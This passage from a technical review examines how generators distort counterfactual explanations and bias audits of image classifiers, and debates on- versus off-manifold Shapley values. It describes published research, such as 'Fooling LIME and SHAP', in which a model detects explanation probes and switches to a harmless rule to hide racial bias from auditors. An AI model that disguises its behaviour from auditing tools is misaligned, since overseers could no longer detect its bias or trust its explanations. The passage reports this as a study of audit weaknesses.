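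The researchers also take the judges' low agreement to mean that most of these classifiers rely on features that don't really define the class, which should reduce users' trust. But agreement depends on the explanation method as well as the classifier. One judge's agreement with ConvNeXt's edits fell from 40 to 5 percent when the researchers turned off cone projection, even though the network was the same. Agreement between judges is also closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness. If a classifier recognized leopards by a photographer's watermark, a faithful edit would add the watermark, and judges that ignore watermarks would count the edit as a failure.

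### Flaws planted on purpose

An untrained network can expose content that the classifier had no part in, but it can't show whether an explanation leaves out something a classifier does use. A planted flaw can. Bender and colleagues planted flaws in three kinds of picture:

- They added a copyright tag to the corner of celebrity portraits so that it tended to appear with smiles, then trained a smile classifier on them.
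- They drew a square on a plain background, in a dataset called Square. The correct label depends on the brightness of the square, but the brightness of the background usually goes with it. The background covers more pixels and never moves, so the classifier learns to rely on it.
- They took microscope images of tissue from a collection called Camelyon17, choosing malignant samples from one hospital and benign samples from another. The classifier can then use any visible difference between the hospitals.

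They compared DiME and ACE with two other methods, FastDiME and SCE. FastDiME is a quicker version of DiME that uses a one-step estimate of the clean picture and a mask. SCE, their own method and the predecessor of SCE-LITE-HQ, follows the gradient of a smoothed surrogate, undoes unnecessary changes at every step, and prevents a second counterfactual from repeating the changes in the first.

Besides counting flips, Bender and colleagues trained a new network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights. The *non-adversarial rate* is the share of successful edits that also flip the new network's prediction. An edit that depends on the original's exact weights should usually fail this test. The researchers also gave the counterfactuals to a simulated user who knows the correct answers and proposes corrections to the training data, then retrained the classifier. The *gain*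 is the percentage of the classifier's errors that disappeared on pictures without the misleading correlation. If accuracy on these pictures rises from 70 to 85 percent, for example, the gain is 50.

Each cell gives the flip rate, the non-adversarial rate and the gain, in that order:

| Method | Copyright tag | Square | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 / 55.9 / 37.8 | 3.4 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 56.5 / 29.2 / 7.0 |
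| DiME | 88.5 / 12.4 / 3.0 | 31.9 / 28.4 / 9.3 | 93.0 / 44.6 / −3.8 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 / 14.8 / 8.25 | 24.0 / 36.7 / −3.3 | 77.5 / 60.0 / 16.3 |
| SCE | 94.0 / 100.0 / 69.6 | 100.0 / 96.1 / 93.4 | 53.0 / 100.0 / 22.0 |

A high flip rate did not guarantee a useful explanation. DiME flipped the classifier's answer for 93 percent of the tissue images, but retraining with its counterfactuals made the classifier slightly worse. ACE had a perfect non-adversarial rate on Square, but this means little because it flipped only 3.4 percent of the pictures.

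Bender and colleagues also measured how often an edit changed the dominant feature, as a percentage of how often that feature really dominates. On Square, where the dominant feature is the background, SCE scored 103.9 percent, ACE 36.7, FastDiME 7.4 and DiME 0. DiME flipped almost a third of the classifier's answers on Square without revealing the planted flaw. The difference more likely comes from how the methods search than from the generator, because all four used the same implementation of a diffusion model and SCE changed the background easily.

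As with SCE-LITE-HQ, SCE leads in the non-adversarial rate partly because one imitation of the classifier guides the search and another judges the results. SCE also leads in the gain, which doesn't have this problem, although its gain on the tagged portraits dropped from 69.6 to 30.9 when a vision transformer replaced the original classifier. However, the gain measures how useful the counterfactuals are for repairing a classifier, and the galaxy experiment by Cao and colleagues suggested that counterfactuals can improve a classifier by adding information it hadn't learned.

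### Removing the generator

Bender and colleagues also removed parts of SCE one at a time on Square. Removing the diffusion model lowered the flip rate from 100 to 48.5 percent and the non-adversarial rate from 96.1 to 41.4 percent. The product of these two rates, which is the share of all attempted edits that flipped both the classifier and its imitation, fell from 96 to 20 percent. The score for changing the background fell from 103.9 to 55.1 percent, and the gain fell from 93.4 to 32.8.

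This is good evidence in the generator's favour, because the correct explanation was known in advance and the generator helped the method find it, not just produce better-looking pictures. SCE's advantage from using a surrogate doesn't explain the difference, since both versions used one.

But the generator alone wasn't enough. When Bender and colleagues kept it but removed the smoothed surrogate, SCE flipped only 2 percent of the answers. When they removed the parts that limit unnecessary changes, the background score fell to 25.8 percent, lower than when they removed the generator. DiME and FastDiME, which both use a generator, had lower non-adversarial rates on Square than SCE did without one.

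Square is also an easy case for a generator because four numbers describe every picture. A diffusion model can learn nearly all the ways the pictures vary. A portrait has far more features, many of them correlated, which gives the generator more chances to omit one or to change several together.

When an explanation reveals a planted flaw, the generator may have contributed to that result. If it was trained on the tagged portraits, it could also have learned that tags and smiles go together, and so add a tag whenever it adds a smile. Checking for this requires using the same generator to explain a second classifier that doesn't have the flaw.

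### A smile classifier that relies on gender

In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) trained two classifiers to recognize smiles. One learned from portraits in which the smiling people were men, and the other from portraits in which smiles were equally common among men and women. Their method, Progressive Exaggeration, uses a GAN that takes the desired classifier output as an input and gradually changes a face to match it. A separate network then judged whether each edited face had a different gender from the original. Their *confounding metric* is the percentage of faces judged to have changed gender.

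They wanted this percentage to be high for the biased classifier and low for the unbiased one. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, objected that a biased classifier may not rely entirely on gender, so an explanation could also exaggerate the bias. They therefore compared the metric with a direct measure of the difference between the classifier's accuracy on men and on women.

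They tested Progressive Exaggeration and two methods that search the latent space of a VAE. Their own method, DiVE, uses a VAE whose training encourages each coordinate to control a separate feature. The other, xGEM+, is an older method with an ordinary VAE of the same architecture as DiVE's. The table gives the percentage of edits that changed the person's gender, with the accuracy gap in the last row:

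| Method | Biased, towards smiling | Biased, towards not smiling | Unbiased, towards smiling | Unbiased, towards not smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 12 | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| xGEM+ | 29 | 33 | 13 | 15 |
| DiVE | 22 | 36 | 10 | 7 |
| Accuracy gap (points) | 75 | 67 | 4 | 0 |

Measured against the accuracy gap, all three methods changed gender too rarely for the biased classifier and too often for the unbiased one. But the accuracy gap measures something different from how often explanations change gender. Suppose a classifier computes $m + 2g$, where $m$ is the strength of the smile and $g$ runs from 0 for a typical woman to 1 for a typical man, and answers "smiling" when the score is above 1.5. It recognizes every typical smiling man (score 3) and misses every typical smiling woman (score 1), an accuracy gap of 100 points. For the smiling woman at $(1, 0)$, the nearest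 point where the answer flips is $(1.1, 0.2)$. Changes in gender-related features supply 0.4 of the 0.5 points needed, but a judge that calls a face male only above $g = 0.5$ would record no change of gender. Faithful explanations can therefore produce a low percentage of recorded gender changes.

The results for the unbiased classifier are more troubling because 7 to 15 percent of the edits changed the person's gender, even though the classifier's accuracy hardly depended on it. The classifier may still use gender in some pictures, and the judge may have made mistakes on generated faces, but a likely cause is that the generator links smiles with gender. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) treats a change in a feature that shouldn't matter as a possible sign that the classifier has learned a shortcut. A developer who interpreted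 one of these edits that way would probably suspect an unbiased classifier.

Comparing the two classifiers is more informative than either percentage alone. For edits towards "not smiling", DiVE changed gender in 36 percent of pictures for the biased classifier and 7 percent for the unbiased one. DiVE's VAE wasn't trained on the biased portraits, so the difference of 29 percentage points is good evidence that the biased classifier affected the explanations. The difference for Progressive Exaggeration was almost as large, at 27 points, but some of its gender changes could come from a biased GAN. Rodríguez and colleagues note that this GAN trains on the same data as the classifier, and Singla and colleagues point out that bias in a GAN's training data carries over into its pictures.

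People often missed the planted flaw even when they saw the explanations. For each classifier, Singla and colleagues showed crowd workers edited versions of 200 portraits and asked whether only the smile was changing or both the smile and the gender. For the biased classifier, the workers chose "smile and gender" only 12.5 percent of the time. The workers saw one classifier's explanations at a time, and Singla and colleagues note that the gender change is much easier to see when the two classifiers' explanations of the same portrait are side by side. A developer usually can't make that comparison, having only the classifier that needs explaining.

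### Changing the generator

Rodríguez and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the generator. For a classifier that judges whether a face is young, they counted explanations that changed the classifier's answer without changing the person's apparent age, according to a judge network. They consider such explanations more valuable because they can reveal unexpected weaknesses. xGEM+ produced them 18.6 percent of the time with its ordinary VAE and 34.6 percent with DiVE's VAE. A developer using the ordinary VAE would thus have found fewer apparent weaknesses in the same classifier.

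An adversarial example would also count as a success here, since it changes the classifier's answer but not the judge's. The judge network may also exaggerate the differences between methods. The best version of DiVE reached 51.1 percent on this test. In a separate study of many facial attributes, 20 people found the main attribute unchanged in 41.9 percent of that version's counterfactuals and 38.4 percent of those from xGEM+, a much smaller gap than on the judge's test.

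In another experiment, Rodríguez and colleagues trained a VAE on images of 32 characters, then used it to explain a classifier of 16 characters the VAE had never seen. They had planted a flaw by giving each of those 16 its own set of fonts, so the classifier could use the font to recognize the character. DiVE still found edits that changed the classifier's answer but not the judge's, and did so more successfully than xGEM+. This suggests that a generator doesn't have to share the classifier's training data to expose the classifier's weaknesses. However, the measure doesn't show whether the edits changed the font, so it is only indirect evidence that DiVE found the planted flaw.

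Newer generators still produce linked changes. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) notes that fast diffusion-based methods such as TIME often change hair colour and gender together, or make changes too weak to see clearly.

The error reductions that Zeid and Bender reported for SCE-LITE-HQ also came from planted-flaw tests. On the tissue images, its gain was about twice SCE's, but its non-adversarial rate was lower (75.8 percent compared with 95.3 percent). Zeid and Bender planted the other flaw in a hair-colour classifier by training it on portraits in which most blond people were women and most dark-haired people were men. On this task, DiME had the highest gain, just ahead of SCE-LITE-HQ, but the lowest non-adversarial rate (19.5 percent). The counterfactuals that were most useful for repairing a classifier were therefore not the ones that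 did best on the test for adversarial changes.

The non-adversarial rate can also vary between evaluations. On the tissue images, FastDiME scored 60.0 percent in the earlier study by Bender and colleagues and 36.0 percent in the later one, although both studies report the same gain of 16.3. Zeid and Bender had reimplemented the older methods and retuned their settings.

One comparison suggests that much of a helper model's benefit may be available without the helper. On the ordinary blond-hair task, the surrogate nearly doubled the share of non-adversarial flips, to 86.7 percent. SmoothGrad, which averages the classifier's own gradient over several noisy copies of a picture, reached 80.0 percent. It flipped the answer of the smoothed network used to evaluate the results less often (in 56 percent of all attempts, compared with 72 percent for the surrogate), but it doesn't introduce a second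 classifier whose biases could affect the picture.

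## Can generated faces and medical scans measure a classifier's bias?

In a counterfactual explanation, the classifier's responses help determine what changes in the picture. To measure bias, researchers often instead choose an attribute that shouldn't affect the classifier's answer, such as makeup for a smile classifier. They use a generator to change it in many faces and record how much the classifier's output changes. The classifier doesn't influence these edits, so the edited pictures are unlikely to be adversarial examples. But the generator produces every difference between the original and edited faces, including unintended ones.

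### Adding makeup to a face

Ordinary photographs can suggest a bias without showing its cause. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) trained a smile classifier on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits labeled for 40 attributes. Among people who weren't smiling, the classifier wrongly detected a smile in 19.0 percent of those with heavy makeup and 12.3 percent of the others. Makeup could explain the gap, but so could any other difference between the groups, such as hair.

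To change makeup alone, Denton and colleagues trained a GAN on the same collection, along with an encoder that estimates a photograph's latent code. They took the codes of 800 portraits with heavy makeup and 800 without, and found the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, $d$, is the makeup direction. Moving a code $z$ along $d$ adds makeup to the face, and moving it the other way removes makeup. If $f$ is the classifier's smile score, from 0 to 1, and $G$ is the generator, the classifier's sensitivity to the edit is the average change in the score:

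$$S = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(G(z + d)) - f(G(z))\big]$$

Increases for some faces can cancel decreases for others, so Denton and colleagues also counted how often the answer flipped in each direction.

A large $S$ has two possible explanations. The classifier may respond to makeup, or it may respond to something else that differs in the edited faces. For example, suppose an edit adds heavy makeup and also takes the hair halfway from light to dark. One classifier adds 0.1 to the smile score for heavy makeup and doesn't use hair. Another doesn't use makeup but adds 0.2 for a full change from light to dark hair. The sensitivity to the "makeup" edit is 0.1 for both.

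Denton and colleagues tried to prevent this by balancing the labels. When they looked for the makeup direction, they made smiles equally common in portraits with and without makeup, so that the direction wouldn't also encode smiling. This seems to have worked, since the mouth looked nearly the same in edited faces even when the classifier's prediction flipped. They also balanced the label for gender, with less success. Makeup edits still changed the style or colour of the hair, and sometimes its length, or added or removed a beard. They attribute these changes to correlations in the training data, the same entanglement that affects counterfactual images.

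The researchers consider some extra changes appropriate. When they made faces older, the hair often changed colour or thinned, which people see as part of ageing. They therefore proposed asking people to compare the original and edited faces and rate how much each attribute differed, including those that nobody meant to change. Averaging the hair ratings over many makeup edits, for example, would show how far hair might account for the classifier's response. They left this study for later and relied on their own inspection of the pictures.

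### Asking people what changed

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) used StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, to test classifiers that label a face male or female. People first rated 5,000 random faces, and the researchers used these ratings to find directions for skin colour, hair length, perceived gender and other attributes. They then generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, with one face for each combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Within each set, they kept the rest of the face as constant as the generator allowed.

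People rated these 8,000 faces too. Five people judged each of the 13,000 pictures for seven attributes and for how fake it looked, for a total of 520,000 ratings. The ratings cost 1.2 cents each, or about $6,200 in all, and took around ten hours to collect.

An existing classifier could have labelled the faces more cheaply, as in a related study, but Balakrishnan and colleagues generally avoided this because the classifier's own biases would affect the audit. For instance, if the classifier had learned to treat short hair as a sign of a man, moving a face along the gender direction to make it look more male would also shorten its hair. The problem might then not show up when the same classifier rated the results.

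The human ratings also served as the correct answers. In one case, the generator was supposed to produce a woman but people saw a man, so the correct answer for the classifier was "male".

To reduce entanglement, the researchers adjusted each direction to run parallel to the boundaries for all the other attributes, so that moving along it wouldn't cross them. Before this step, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The effect was much less apparent afterwards. The adjustment can't remove changes in attributes that nobody rated, and it doesn't always remove changes in rated ones. For example, lengthening a man's hair still often added a beard.

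A regression can correct for some of what remains. For each face $i$, it predicts the classifier's error $e_i$ from the rated attributes $x_{ij}$:

$$e_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the part of the error that the attributes don't predict, and $\beta_j$ estimates how much attribute $j$ changes the error when the others stay the same. (Balakrishnan and colleagues used a logistic version, which suits errors between 0 and 1.) Fitting such a regression to the scores of the two smile classifiers above would give coefficients of 0.1 for makeup and 0 for hair for one classifier, and 0 for makeup and 0.2 for hair for the other. The regression works only if makeup and hair sometimes change separately. It also has to include every relevant attribute and leave out any that the attribute of interest affects.

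Rating the generated faces can't make up for faces that the generator rarely produces. StyleGAN2 tended to produce Caucasian-looking faces, which Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute to its training photographs. Steering it towards other parts of its latent space partly compensated. They also say that no tool yet exists to estimate which faces and combinations of attributes a generator can't produce.

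### A disagreement about skin colour

Balakrishnan and colleagues compared their results with those from the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits of members of six national parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa. In an earlier study, three commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on the dark-skinned women in these portraits than on anyone else. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers of their own and found the same pattern on their copy of the benchmark.

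On the generated faces, both classifiers again made more errors on women than on men, but skin colour had a negligible effect. They made more errors on women with short hair than on women with longer hair, and age, facial hair and makeup also affected the error rate. The benchmark results probably differ because the benchmark contains almost no light-skinned women with short hair, so errors due to short hair fall mostly on dark-skinned women and look like errors due to skin colour.

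The results on the parliament portraits suggest correcting the classifier by adding more dark-skinned women to its training data, whereas the results on the generated faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, and more children and teenagers.

The generated faces don't invalidate the earlier finding, because the portraits measure unequal error rates in one group of real people, while the generated faces are meant to identify what causes them. If dark-skinned women in some population more often have short hair, the classifier will misclassify them more often, whatever the cause.

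The generator also tended to add earrings when it made a dark-skinned face look female. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed this only after collecting the ratings, so the regression couldn't correct for it. Earrings may help a classifier recognize dark-skinned women, so they could hide errors it would make on women without them. The finding that skin colour had no effect is therefore less certain than the finding that women's hair length had one.

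*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extends the approach to systems that decide whether two pictures show the same person. An edit to skin colour may change who the face seems to be, so people have to judge identity as well. The study collected 555,000 human annotations for 48,000 pairs of generated faces.

### What to compare an edited face with

If an audit starts from a real photograph, the generator first has to reconstruct it, and the reconstruction is never perfect. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) therefore compares each edited portrait with the generator's unedited reconstruction instead of the original photograph, so errors that appear in both pictures don't count as effects of the edit.

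They audited a classifier that labels celebrities "attractive" or not. Their bias score is the share of pictures that an edit moves into the "attractive" class minus the share that it moves out. As a comparison, they also mirrored and brightened the pictures:

| Change to the picture | Labels that changed | Share of those changing to "attractive" | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
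| Brightened | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |

Brightening the images changed slightly more labels than black hair and pale skin did, but about equally in both directions, so the number of changed labels alone would have been misleading. The comparison is also some evidence that pale skin affects the labels not only by making the picture lighter.

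Comparing edited pictures with reconstructions doesn't rule out other side effects. If the generator also smoothed the skin or added makeup whenever it made a face paler, those changes would appear only in the edited picture and push the score in one direction. People found the edited pictures as realistic as the reconstructions, but that doesn't show that only the skin and hair changed. Dash and colleagues also retrained the classifier to give both versions of a face the same answer, which lowered the score for black hair and pale skin from 0.159 to 0.032. The classifier may have become fairer, or it may only have stopped responding to this generator's side effects. Dash and colleagues warn that the generator may fail in unknown ways and that the method isn't suitable for deployment.

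All these audits test attributes that someone thought of in advance. *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier* (Li and Xu, 2021) instead searches the latent space for a direction along which the classifier's output changes as much as possible. A penalty steers the search away from the attribute the classifier is supposed to detect and from biases the auditor already knows about. People then look at a series of images along the new direction and name what changes. This can reveal a bias nobody suspected, but if several things change together, people may name the most noticeable one instead of the one that affects the classifier.

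### Exaggerated sex and race in medical scans

Medical scans pose a further difficulty, because a person probably couldn't rate a patient's race from a chest X-ray. Researchers instead usually measure unintended changes with *attribute predictors*, which are classifiers trained on real scans, despite the risk that Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted to avoid.

*Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation* (Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues, 2024) examines a chest X-ray generator that *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) introduced partly to help study bias. The generator, a kind of VAE, receives a scan along with the patient's age, sex, race and whether the patient has a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). A user can change one of these attributes and have the generator redraw the scan.

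Xia and colleagues scored the predictors by AUC, which measures how well a predictor separates scans with an attribute from scans without it. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. Editing the effusion raised the score for race from 93.8 on real scans to 97.3, and editing sex raised the score for effusion from 94.2 to 97.8. The edits made the patients' recorded race or health status easier to detect rather than switching it, which Xia and colleagues call *attribute amplification*. Editing the effusion raised the score for sex by only 0.1, but that score was already 99.6.

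The cause was a late stage of training, in which a predictor checks whether the redrawn scan shows all the requested attributes. Suppose a patient has a mild effusion, and the predictor gives it a probability of 0.65. When the user changes only the patient's race, this training still pushes the probability of an effusion towards 1, so the generator draws a more obvious effusion. Xia and colleagues changed the target for unedited attributes to the probability the predictor gave for the original scan, here 0.65. This removed the increase for race and cut the increase for effusion from 3.6 points to 0.3.

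Amplification could make a fair classifier look biased. In a hypothetical audit of an effusion classifier, 80 patients are healthy and 20 have an effusion. The generator changes each patient's sex but also makes healthy patients look healthier and sick patients look sicker, which lowers the classifier's score by 0.1 for every healthy patient and raises it by 0.1 for every sick one. The average change is −0.06, even though the classifier doesn't use sex. A real preference for one sex should change the score in opposite directions for men edited into women and women edited into men. Here the average change would be −0.06 for both groups if they had the same share of sick patients, which is a warning sign of amplification.

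### Separate weights for separate attributes

Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, found amplification in diffusion models too, with a different cause. To make an edit stronger, users commonly take the model's implicit classifier, which is the difference between its noise estimates with a description $c$ and without one ($\varnothing$), and multiply it by a weight $\omega$:

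$$\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) + \omega\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

This is *classifier-free guidance*. The description contains the patient's sex and race as well as the effusion, so a larger weight exaggerates all of them. The factored version splits the description into the attributes that the edit should affect, $c_{\text{aff}}$, and those that should stay the same, $c_{\text{inv}}$, and gives each part its own weight:

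$$\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) + \omega_{\text{aff}}\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_{\text{aff}}) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)\big] + \omega_{\text{inv}}\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_{\text{inv}}) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

The table shows the predictors' AUC after edits to the effusion. The factored version used a weight of 3 for the effusion and 1.2 for the rest.

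| Attribute | Single weight of 1 | Single weight of 3 | Factored weights | Real scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion (edited) | 80.8 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 93.8 |
| Race | 78.3 | 93.8 | 79.3 | 86.4 |
| Sex | 94.6 | 99.9 | 95.2 | 99.1 |

Raising the single weight from 1 to 3 increased the score for race by 15.5 points, nearly as much as it increased the score for the effusion. With factored weights, the score for race rose by only 1.0 point and the score for sex by 0.6, while the effusion became even clearer.

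The researchers measured these changes from the pictures made with a weight of 1, but the last column suggests that race and sex are already harder to detect in those pictures than in real scans. Factored guidance doesn't correct this, and it also produces effusions that are easier to detect than real ones. The comparison with real scans is rough because the generated scans came from a smaller, specially balanced sample. Even so, a classifier that performs equally well for every group on such obvious effusions might treat the groups differently when the effusion is faint.

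A stronger weight on one attribute can also weaken another attribute. When the researchers edited the apparent age of faces with factored weights of 3 and 1.2, the gender score fell from 95.7 to 90.0.

Amplification is visible in breast scans. Some scans show small circular markers on the skin, and editing tissue density with a single strong weight added more of them. An auditor might then attribute a classifier's response to tissue density when it was responding to the markers. Factored guidance suppressed the extra markers, but only because markers were on the generator's list of attributes. The user also has to specify in advance which attributes affect which others. An attribute missing from the list, like the earrings in the face audit, has no weight to adjust and no predictor to detect it.

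### Simulating a patient or explaining a classifier

The X-ray generators in these studies are meant to simulate what a patient's scan would look like if the patient had a different sex or an effusion. A picture is correct if it matches what would happen in the body. Dash and colleagues note, for instance, that age may affect the relative sizes of the organs, so a realistic picture of an older patient should change those sizes too.

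A generator used to explain a classifier should show what the classifier responds to, even if no patient would ever change in that way. *DeCoDEx* (Fathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model for this purpose in medical imaging. The diffusion model is guided by an additional model that detects confounders, such as artifacts in the scans, so the explanation depends partly on what that model can detect.

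The amplification figures therefore aren't error rates for explanations. A simulator that is perfect by its own standard could still change several things at once, which would make it a poor tool for finding out which of them a classifier uses. But an explanation method could exaggerate unedited attributes in the same way if it gives its generator a written description or a class label, or trains it with a predictor. Xia and colleagues (2024) name explanations among the uses that amplification could harm. Medical counterfactuals made without a generator avoid this particular risk.

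### When to check the result on real images

A consistent change in a classifier's output is good evidence that the classifier responds to something in the edited pictures. Showing that it responds to one particular attribute also requires ratings of everything else that might have changed. With those ratings, an audit can test combinations that are rare in photo collections, like men with long hair.

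A finding of no bias needs confirmation at least as much as a finding of bias, because the generator may be unable to produce the feature that causes the classifier's errors, or may add a cue that prevents them. Estimating how often a classifier will fail in practice also requires real images, since the auditor decides how common each attribute is in a generated set.

If the face audit by Balakrishnan and colleagues is right, the classifiers should make about as many errors on light skin as on dark skin among women with short hair who are otherwise alike. Photographs could test this, but the parliament portraits include too few light-skinned women with short hair, so someone would have to collect more. In an earlier study, researchers tested skin colour without a generator by changing it in photographs of real people, but they considered the same approach too laborious for hair length.

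## Should an explanation stay close to realistic data?

Even with a perfect generator, we would still have to decide whether an explanation should stay close to realistic data. Researchers have debated this most precisely for Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features. With only two features, the dispute can be worked out by hand. The same choice arises when a method fills in a deleted part of a photograph or edits a portrait.

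### Dividing a prediction between two features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its players. In an explanation, the players are features, such as a person's age and income, and the earnings are the model's output $f(x)$. Reveal the features one at a time, record how much each one changes the expected output, and average over every possible order. If $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, then feature $i$ out of $n$ receives the credit

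$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

A model can't run on part of an input, so something has to stand in for the unknown features. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, define two options:

$$v_{\text{off}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x')}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big] \qquad v_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x' \mid x_S)}\big[f(x')\big]$$

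The off-manifold version copies the unknown features from a random example in the data, ignoring the known ones. This can produce impossible combinations, such as a six-year-old with a mortgage. The on-manifold version draws the unknown features only from examples that match the known ones. Many papers call the off-manifold version "interventional" and the on-manifold version "observational".

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and are 1 or −1 with equal probability, so both have a mean of zero. The model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. We want to explain its output of 1 for the input $(1, 1)$.

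When neither feature is known, the expected output is 0. When $x_1$ is known, it is 1, whether or not $x_2$ is known too. The two versions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Off the manifold, $x_1$ is still random and the expected output is 0. On the manifold, $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so the expected output is 1. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\text{off-manifold:} \quad \phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 0) = 0$$

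$$\text{on-manifold:} \quad \phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0) = 0.5$$

To supporters of the off-manifold version, the on-manifold result is simply wrong, because half the credit goes to a feature that the model ignores. Supporters of the on-manifold version reply that several different models would produce the same output for every input that actually occurs:

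| Model | Off-manifold credit for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | On-manifold credit for $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $2x_1 - x_2$ | 2 and −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

On this view, models that always behave the same in practice should get the same explanation.

### The case for realistic inputs

Off-manifold credit depends on the model's outputs for inputs that never occur. Let $a$ be its output for $(1, -1)$ and $b$ its output for $(-1, 1)$. The same steps as before give $x_1$ a credit of $(2 + a - b)/4$. A model that follows $x_1$ on all real data can therefore receive any credit for $x_1$, including zero, depending on $a$ and $b$.

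*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how someone could exploit unrealistic inputs to hide a model's bias. LIME and SHAP are popular explanation methods that change some features of an input and observe how the model's output changes. LIME fits a simple linear model to the results, and SHAP uses them to estimate Shapley values. The altered inputs look so unlike real data that an ordinary classifier can learn to recognize them. Slack and colleagues therefore built a model that makes biased decisions about real inputs but switches to a harmless rule when it detects an altered one.

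Slack and colleagues tested this on records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. For real defendants, their model predicted a high risk of reoffending if the person was African American and a low risk otherwise. For altered inputs, it used one or two invented features unrelated to race. The researchers report that neither LIME nor SHAP flagged race as important. The method works like the fooling circuit that Geirhos and colleagues built for feature visualizations.

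A model can also hide a bias without detecting altered inputs. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 percent of the data, but its off-manifold credit for sex was zero. The on-manifold credits of the two networks were similar. In the two-feature case, the further training is like replacing the model $x_1$ with the model $x_2$, where $x_1$ is sex and $x_2$ is another feature that reveals it.

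Frye and colleagues also tested a case with no deception. They generated examples with 20 features that normally agree, apart from some noise. In 1 percent of the examples, the first five features disagreed with the rest. A standard outlier detector found these examples with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation should give the most credit to those five features. Off-manifold explanations failed about a quarter of the time when there was little noise and two thirds of the time when there was more. On-manifold explanations failed far less often. The off-manifold method created new outliers by mixing features from different examples, and the detector responded to those as well.

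This test somewhat favours on-manifold values, because it compares an explanation with what is unusual about the data instead of with how the detector computes its score. But it shows that impossible inputs can distort an explanation even when nobody intends to mislead.

### The case for breaking the correlations

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish observing a value from setting it. If you see that a man has dark hair, you may expect him to have a fuller beard, but dyeing his hair won't change his beard. They argue that an explanation of a model should show what happens when someone sets one of its inputs, while the other inputs vary as they usually do, regardless of the value that was set. The off-manifold version works this way.

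Janzing and colleagues distinguish a real person's features from the numbers entered into a program. A person's age may affect their income, or something else may affect both, but the only causal relation that matters inside the computer is that the inputs determine the output. We can therefore find out whether a program uses the number for hair without knowing how hair and beards are related.

Janzing and colleagues also point out that SHAP's creators justified it with the on-manifold formula but used the off-manifold one as an approximation, because the on-manifold formula is hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues believe that the approximation was the right quantity, and that later attempts to "improve" SHAP by making it follow the data more closely were a mistake.

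The portrait classifier from earlier sections shows how much credit can go to an unused feature. It uses only hair darkness, which has a correlation of 0.8 with beard fullness. For a man with hair at 2 and beard at 1.6, the off-manifold credit is 2 for the hair and 0 for the beard. On the manifold, knowing the beard alone raises the expected score by $0.8 \times 1.6 = 1.28$. The beard receives half of that, 0.64, which leaves 1.36 for the hair. Crediting the beard is the same mistake a viewer makes after seeing a generator add one, but here the correlation in the data is enough to cause it without a generator.

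The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict whether a person would die within five years. They left body mass index out of the model, but it still received on-manifold credit because it is correlated with features the model used, such as waist circumference.

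Chen and colleagues see a possible use for this, since a model that excludes a sensitive feature may still depend on it through other features. But on-manifold credit can't show whether this dependence is unfair. Suppose a hiring model uses only a relevant qualification that more men than women have. Sex will receive credit, just as it would if the model used the qualification only to guess a person's sex.

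### "True to the model" and "true to the data"

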